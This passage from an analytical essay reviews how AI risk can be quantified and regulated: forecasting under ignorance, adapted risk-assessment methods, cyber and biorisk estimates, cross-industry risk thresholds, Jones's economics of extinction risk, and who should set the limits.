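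Forecasters can report how much they don't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with three visible sides, one of which has a star, and three unknown sides. Judging by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "belief" of 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance.

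Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may therefore mean different things. One may have strong evidence on both sides, with a belief and a plausibility of 25 percent each. The other may know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent. If a regulator set a limit of 1 percent, the second expert's belief would be under it but the plausibility would be far over it. Regulators setting a risk threshold for AI would have to specify which figure it applies to, much as the NRC had to choose between the mean and the median.

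### A system without defined limits

Before estimating a system's risk, an engineer describes what the system is for and the conditions in which it should work. For a driverless car this description is called the operational design domain, and a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that general-purpose models have no such description, and so many possible uses that evaluating their risk is intractable. Most AI audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where anyone will use it. By this standard a capability test is not a hazard analysis, because it measures what a model can do without tracing how a particular use could hurt someone.

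Khlaaf also rejects using fault trees for AI. Fault trees suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at random, so engineers can measure how often a pump fails to start. Software fails systematically, meaning that a flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, until someone changes the design. Makers of safety-critical software therefore rely on strict development methods and mathematical checks more than on failure rates. Most of those checks don't work for machine learning either, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

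Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors look for hazards in how the application, the people involved, the parts of the system, the groups that discrimination law protects and the assets at stake interact. For example, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few patients with darker skin may mistake their cancers for harmless marks. Assessors then rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, in words if they lack numbers. Khlaaf describes finding the likelihood as an open problem and does not try to solve it.

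In a TIME essay, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), Khlaaf calls for AI companies to examine the hardware, software and data of systems in high-risk uses as rigorously as nuclear regulators examine plants. Those regulators check every component, down to the concrete, because small faults can combine into disasters. Khlaaf also wants companies to deal with present harms such as discrimination instead of concentrating on hypothetical extinction, and opposes a general licensing scheme for AI models, arguing that it would reserve basic technology for a privileged few. The essay does not mention PRA or numerical safety goals, so Khlaaf is asking for the engineering discipline that preceded them.

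Assessing each use separately works well for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but it helps less against criminals or terrorists, who will not stay within the uses the developer intended.

### Adapting the engineers' tools

Some researchers accept much of this criticism but still think methods from other industries can help. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques. Several help a company list risks, for example by writing scenarios. Others trace causes and effects or collect expert judgements, as Delphi studies do. Another, system-theoretic process analysis, which Khlaaf also recommends, is used to find dangerous interactions between parts that each work as designed. Koessler and Schuett urged AI companies to use these techniques but warned that the techniques would not be enough.

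Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to adapt the nuclear method itself. They agree that analysts cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and add that an AI system may find routes to failure that no diagram contains. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method replaces the list of components with a list of the system's "aspects":

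1. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools and access it has, looking for hazards under each heading. The fixed list is meant to stop them from examining only the dangers that everyone already discusses.
2. They trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society. They work forwards from what the system can do and backwards from the harms they want to prevent.
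3. They break each scenario into smaller parts and place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, using reference examples as a guide. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.
4. A workbook combines the results into a report card with overall risk levels, which decision-makers consider along with other evidence.

Giving a broad range for a probability is more honest than giving a precise figure, but the uncertainty grows when analysts multiply ranges together. If each of the three steps in a hypothetical pathway has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the probability of the whole pathway is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If the risk threshold also fell in that range, analysts could not tell whether the risk was above or below it.

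The workbook is available to developers and regulators, but no published assessment of a real model appears to have tested the method. A basic test would be to have two teams assess the same model and see whether they arrive at the same bands. Until someone does this, the framework mainly makes assumptions visible, which is useful when people disagree about them.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

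SaferAI's proposal that developers set a numerical risk tolerance works only if someone can estimate the risk, and its researchers have tried to do so for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for a particular attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

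One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues estimate that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 percent succeed and that each success costs about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4 percent is itself the product of the probabilities of each step, including 65 percent for spreading through the victim's network and 80 percent for encrypting the data and disabling recovery. Each is the chance of success once the attacker has completed the previous step, so the estimates can account for some dependence between steps.

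Reported ransom payments provide a rough check on this baseline. The model implies that these groups receive about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to everyone thought to be in the same trade gives about $600 million, compared with a reported world total of $813 million in 2024. The two totals are encouragingly close, although the scaling assumes that everyone in the trade earns about the same.

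Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks to estimate what AI adds to the risk. Cybench contains competition puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For a given task, experts assumed that attackers had an AI system able to solve it and every easier one, then estimated each factor in the risk model. A system that solved harder tasks might, for instance, raise an attacker's chance of breaking in.

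The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study of the ransomware model. For each factor and task, each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The group then discussed the answers in an online workshop and estimated again. A full set was 50 such estimates per person. For the other eight models, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

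With the AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the amateur invoice fraud scenario, where AI can write personalised emails and gather information on victims. The estimates rose again for an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained the increase. More attempts per attacker were never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts expected more active criminals to attract the police.

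In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI would hinder these attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The fall may be partly an artefact of this flaw, which could also have reduced some of the seven increases.

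Both humans and simulated experts estimated the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared directly. On the probabilities of individual steps, they differed by 6 percent on average. On quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If two factors are each 70 percent lower, their product is about eleven times smaller. For the total increase in risk, the human estimates were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones. The humans also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities and about harder tasks.

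Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first, and for pinpointing where experts disagree. Even comparisons between scenarios need caution, because eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts whose errors may differ between scenarios.

The results were also soon out of date. The study assumed a Cybench score of 55 percent, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas GPT-4o had scored 12.5 percent in May 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the Cybench tasks it was tested on when allowed 30 attempts at each. For BountyBench the study used a score of 12.5 percent from OpenAI's o3, because the public leaderboard had no results for newer models. Its estimates for "current" AI therefore describe systems well behind today's.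 On Cybench, at least, today's systems are closer to the study's hypothetical AI that solves every task, but the human experts were least certain about the estimates for that AI.

The estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI without safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know how much its safeguards reduce the risk. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they have not yet estimated that chance.

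### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Analysts have far less data on past attacks in biology than in cybercrime. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell back to about 0.4 percent.

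Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level before 2030. Tests indicated that o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of test scores achievable, so this error is a reason to doubt the harder forecast of deaths. It also shows why a conditional estimate is useful. The experts had estimated how much the risk would rise if AI reached that level, and that estimate still applied even though they were wrong about the date. Taken at face value, it meant that the yearly risk without new safeguards was already five times the baseline.

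Nobody can check that factor of five against experience soon. A yearly chance of 0.3 percent means one such epidemic about every 330 years on average, and 1.5 percent means one about every 67. Ten years without one would be 97 percent likely at the lower rate and 86 percent likely at the higher, so it would provide little evidence for choosing between the two estimates.

### Common harms and rare ones

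Ransomware estimates answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because past attacks provide a baseline and future losses can show whether the estimates were roughly right. Lohn likewise considers cyber intrusions common enough for ordinary statistics, while ignorance still dominates any estimate of existential risk. The ransomware estimates are weakest where they infer real damage from a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, so the inference depends on expert judgement. Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence by comparing attackers with and without AI, but nobody can run a realistic trial with state spies, and a trial covers only the AI systems that exist at the time. The biological estimates depend even more on judgement, and neither study makes extinction forecasts any easier to justify.

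Khlaaf's objection also has a partial answer. SaferAI's researchers specify an attacker, a target and a method for each estimate, which gives it a defined setting, even though that setting is a misuse no developer intended. But they cover only nine settings, and estimating the total risk of releasing a model would require many more. The method also works poorly for kinds of attack that do not yet happen, because it multiplies a baseline rate and these attacks have none.

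Both sets of numbers mainly concern people using AI to do harm, whereas the nuclear safety goals cover accidents and exclude sabotage. Neither AI study estimates how often an AI system would cause a disaster through its own faults or by escaping human control. Such a disaster is the closest equivalent to a reactor accident, and Khlaaf's doubts about failure rates apply most directly to it.

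## Where to set the limit, and who should set it

Even with a perfect estimate of a model's risk, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable before judging whether a company should release it. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries have mostly set risk limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from elsewhere, or weighing costs against benefits.

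### Three ways to choose a number

British regulators have looked at the risks of everyday activities such as driving. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, roughly the risk of routine living. Comparing AI with everyday risks has a weakness, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while a person harmed by someone else's AI system may not have chosen the risk or benefited from it.

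Most regulators have copied their limits from others, which may be why so many cap an individual's risk of death at 10⁻⁶ a year. They agree much less about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 100,000. For transporting hazardous materials in the United States, the review recommends, among other things, a limit on individual risk that depends on who is exposed.

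| What the limit covers | Acceptable below | Unacceptable above | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely (US) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | Flight-hour |
| Death of a member of the public, nuclear (UK) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | Plant-year |
| Death of an individual, hazardous transport (US, recommended) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Year |
| 1,000 deaths, transport of dangerous substances (UK) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | Year |
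| 1,000 deaths, fixed installations and tunnels (Switzerland) | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ | Year |

Few regulators have used systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators worked out how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, measuring the benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this kind of analysis because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. But revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific advance never reaches the company that made it possible.

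Experts have no clear favourite among the possible bases for AI risk thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for using cost-benefit analysis, other industries' limits and expert opinion averaged about 0.6 each, while support for using the risks people accept in everyday life averaged almost exactly zero. Respondents also tended to agree (average 0.82) that limits from other industries may not apply to AI.

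### Why the numbers do not transfer directly

A limit per flight-hour suits aviation because regulators know how many people an aircraft carries and how many hours airlines fly. If a regulator allowed an AI model a 10⁻⁹ chance of catastrophe per hour of use, and a million people used it for just under three hours a day, they would produce a billion hours of use a year. The limit would then permit about one catastrophe a year, and the deaths would not be limited to the people using the model.

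The American health objectives apply to each nuclear plant and protect people within 1 mile or 10 miles of it. An AI model has no site boundary, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to count harm anywhere in the world. Under a limit per model, the total risk would also grow with the number of models. If 50 models each had a yearly chance of 10⁻⁴ of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 5 × 10⁻³ a year.

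Even an annual limit may miss harm that takes longer to appear. Koessler and colleagues note that 12 months fits the business cycle, but someone who uses a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but if people have downloaded the model, the company cannot recall it and the risk continues for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

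The strictness of a limit also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in rocket launches. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 10⁻⁴. This is about three times higher than each of the old limits, but it allows about the same total risk because the old limits added up to 9 × 10⁻⁵.

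### One death at a time, or everyone at once

The NRC's figure for prompt death, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, is strict for the neighbours of one reactor. Applied to all 8 billion people on Earth, it would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year. That average could come from thousands of separate accidents, or from a one-in-two-million chance each year that everyone dies. Both would meet a limit on individual risk, because each person's chance of dying is the same. The British upper bound of 10⁻⁴ a year would allow about a 1 percent chance of extinction per century.

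Many regulators therefore add a limit on societal risk, meaning the risk that a single event kills many people. They often draw it as a curve that gives the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the death toll rises tenfold, the expected number of deaths per year is the same for every accident size. A regulator averse to large accidents makes the frequency fall faster, perhaps a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths.

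The argument for this aversion is that a very large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would otherwise limit the damage, whereas a society can learn from smaller accidents. The argument against it is that a death is just as bad when only one person dies, and money spent on preventing a rare disaster might save more lives elsewhere. But a societal limit should not replace the individual one. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Starr's view that democracies use both, while autocratic and military institutions put too much weight on society as a whole.

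If these curves are extended to extinction, the limits become too low for any assessment to show that an AI system meets them. Britain's upper limit for 1,000 deaths in the transport of dangerous substances, one of the more lenient in the table, is 10⁻⁴ a year. Scaled in proportion to 8 billion deaths, it becomes about one in 80 billion a year, even without extra aversion to large accidents. By the standards of ordinary safety regulation, any chance of extinction large enough to estimate would be too high.

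### Risk compared with what?

Some dangers, such as cyberattacks, exist without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, the increase that an AI system causes. They want regulators to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model meets the limit. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 0.1 percent before AI, is 0.4 percent with today's models and would be 0.5 percent with a new one. The risk with the new model would be 0.4 percentage points above the level before AI, but only 0.1 above today's. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, the new model's developer can argue that its own adds nothing. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare their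 models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models has some logic, because withholding a model that is no more dangerous than a free alternative protects nobody and sacrifices its benefits. But if every company reasons this way, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own, as Koessler and colleagues warn. Small increases in risk also accumulate, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each release raises the risk by 10 percent over the one before, the risk is 6.7 times as high after 20 releases.

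European transport regulators avoid it by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. That works less well for AI, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new model joins those already in use. A fixed baseline would keep the standard from drifting as models are added. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, for instance, compared the help its models could give with weapons to what was available on the web in 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company would have to count everything AI has added since, including its competitors' contribution.

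### The Berkeley recommendations

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to turn such principles into specific thresholds. Its paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers mass discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It recommends comparing a model with a suitable baseline, estimating both the likelihood and severity of harm, and adding qualitative assessments where numbers are inadequate. It also recommends wide safety margins, for much the same reasons as the EU Code, and warns that comparing each downloadable model only with the previous one would be "a slippery slope".

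Raman and colleagues' most detailed case concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators ask two groups to plan a fictitious attack, one using only the internet and the other also using an AI model, and experts score the plans. Raman and colleagues would call the risk intolerable if the model raises the chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. They would also call it intolerable if the model improves a plan's accuracy or completeness by 25 points, or if it closes half the gap between novices and experts and that is a gain of at least 10 points.

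The 25-point figure roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used. Raman and colleagues did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths, and it could permit a large increase in risk. Suppose an attack has four stages and a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing each, so the overall chance is one in 10,000. A model that raises each chance to 34 percent stays under the 25-point threshold at every stage but raises the overall chance to about 1.3 percent, more than 130 times higher. Raman and colleagues tell evaluators to consider how capabilities combine, and would ideally supplement their thresholds with a stated risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

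They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, although regulators may weigh benefits against lesser risks. Economists generally assume instead that a large enough benefit can justify some chance of any loss.

### What chance of extinction could be worth taking?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Jones assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and that each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, a figure Jones describes as made up for illustration.

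The calculation depends on how much people would pay to stay alive. American policy implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, so society should continue. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

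How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
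| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 2, life today scores 6 on a scale that cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth could justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. The results are also very sensitive to the assumed danger. If each year of AI carries a 2 percent chance of extinction, the expected loss of 12 percent of consumption exceeds the gain of 10 percent, so society should not start at all for any of the three values of γ.

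Longer lives change the answer because they do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In a single-gamble version that Jones (2025) presented in slides, a society with γ at 3 would accept a risk of 2 percent or less for economic growth alone, but about 25 percent if AI also halved death rates. A person who only wants to live longer has no reason to care whether cancer or AI causes their death, so a large cut in one risk can offset a large increase in the other.

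These figures are the most risk a society would accept if it had to take the technology as it is or leave it. They do not show that society should accept that much risk if it could reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers spend to save a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

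### Consent, fairness and future generations

Jones's calculation describes what a typical person would choose, but people differ in how much risk they would accept. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk than rich people. Someone with γ at 1 might gladly take a risk of extinction that someone with γ at 3 finds outrageous, and neither can opt out. Similarly, a surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on every patient just because the average patient would accept it in the hope of a longer life. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit based on expected harms and benefits leans towards a utilitarian view, and that in some fields the consent of the people affected is itself a criterion for accepting a risk.

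In Jones's simple model, giving more weight to future generations makes little difference to the argument. Extinction would deprive them of their lives, but growth would make them richer, so the extra weight increases the potential loss and the potential gain equally. Their weight matters much more if society can wait for a safer technology, an option the model leaves out. Whether a gamble looks reasonable may then depend on whose lives are counted. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, a ten-year delay means a 40 percent chance of not living to see the benefits. For a civilisation that might last thousands of years, the same delay is worth accepting for even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction.

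Some researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, call for limits as strict as those for nuclear power. The NRC once considered a limit of one in a million per year for large releases of radioactivity, which is 10,000 times lower than the yearly chance of extinction that Jones's society accepts. Part of the reason for the difference is that coal and gas can replace a reactor's electricity, so society gives up relatively little under a strict nuclear limit, whereas Jones compares AI with having no such technology. The case for nuclear-level limits is therefore strongest if there is a safer route to the same benefits, or if nobody has the right to impose this kind of risk on others whatever the benefits.

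### Who decides

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, but want companies to experiment with their own in the meantime. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts mostly opposed letting companies decide alone, an option that averaged −1.43, the lowest score of all 98 statements. Leaving the decision to governments alone was also unpopular, at −0.42, while panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. Respondents worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and thought companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

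The survey also found that respondents from outside the private sector tended to agree that capability thresholds should rest on an acceptable level of risk (0.70), while those from companies were neutral (−0.08). The sample was not representative, since most of the people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. The questions may also have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

Respondents gave less support to input from the general public (0.66) than from academics (1.43), and some doubted that ordinary people know enough to contribute. Limited knowledge is a good reason not to ask the public how likely an AI-assisted attack is, but a weaker reason not to ask what likelihood they would tolerate, which is a question of values. Similarly, the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants in a discussion at the 2025 summit said numerical thresholds can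 hide the value judgements behind them.

Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over the decision about where to set the limit. They draw on Starr, who thought that in a democracy a technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk. They say technologists use the prospect of an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify deploying unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. They reply that the United States developed its methods of risk analysis during a real nuclear arms race and did not treat that race as a reason to abandon safety limits. They add that lower standards could weaken American security, because adversaries could exploit the flaws in hastily adopted systems.

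Their argument is most convincing for military systems, which have a specific use to which established safety standards apply. It is less fair to people who worry about extinction, many of whom want stricter limits. Thresholds are weakened instead by the reasoning that a dangerous technology is coming anyway and the right side must build it first. This applies the argument from competitors' models to countries.

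That reasoning is hard to dismiss entirely, because a country that sets a strict limit alone bears the burden while its people remain exposed to models built elsewhere. But a government that accepts a higher risk for its own citizens also imposes that risk on billions of people who have no vote there, which is just as serious a problem. Respondents to the survey favoured internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14), but the governments that promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds would first have to agree on how much risk their citizens may impose on one another.
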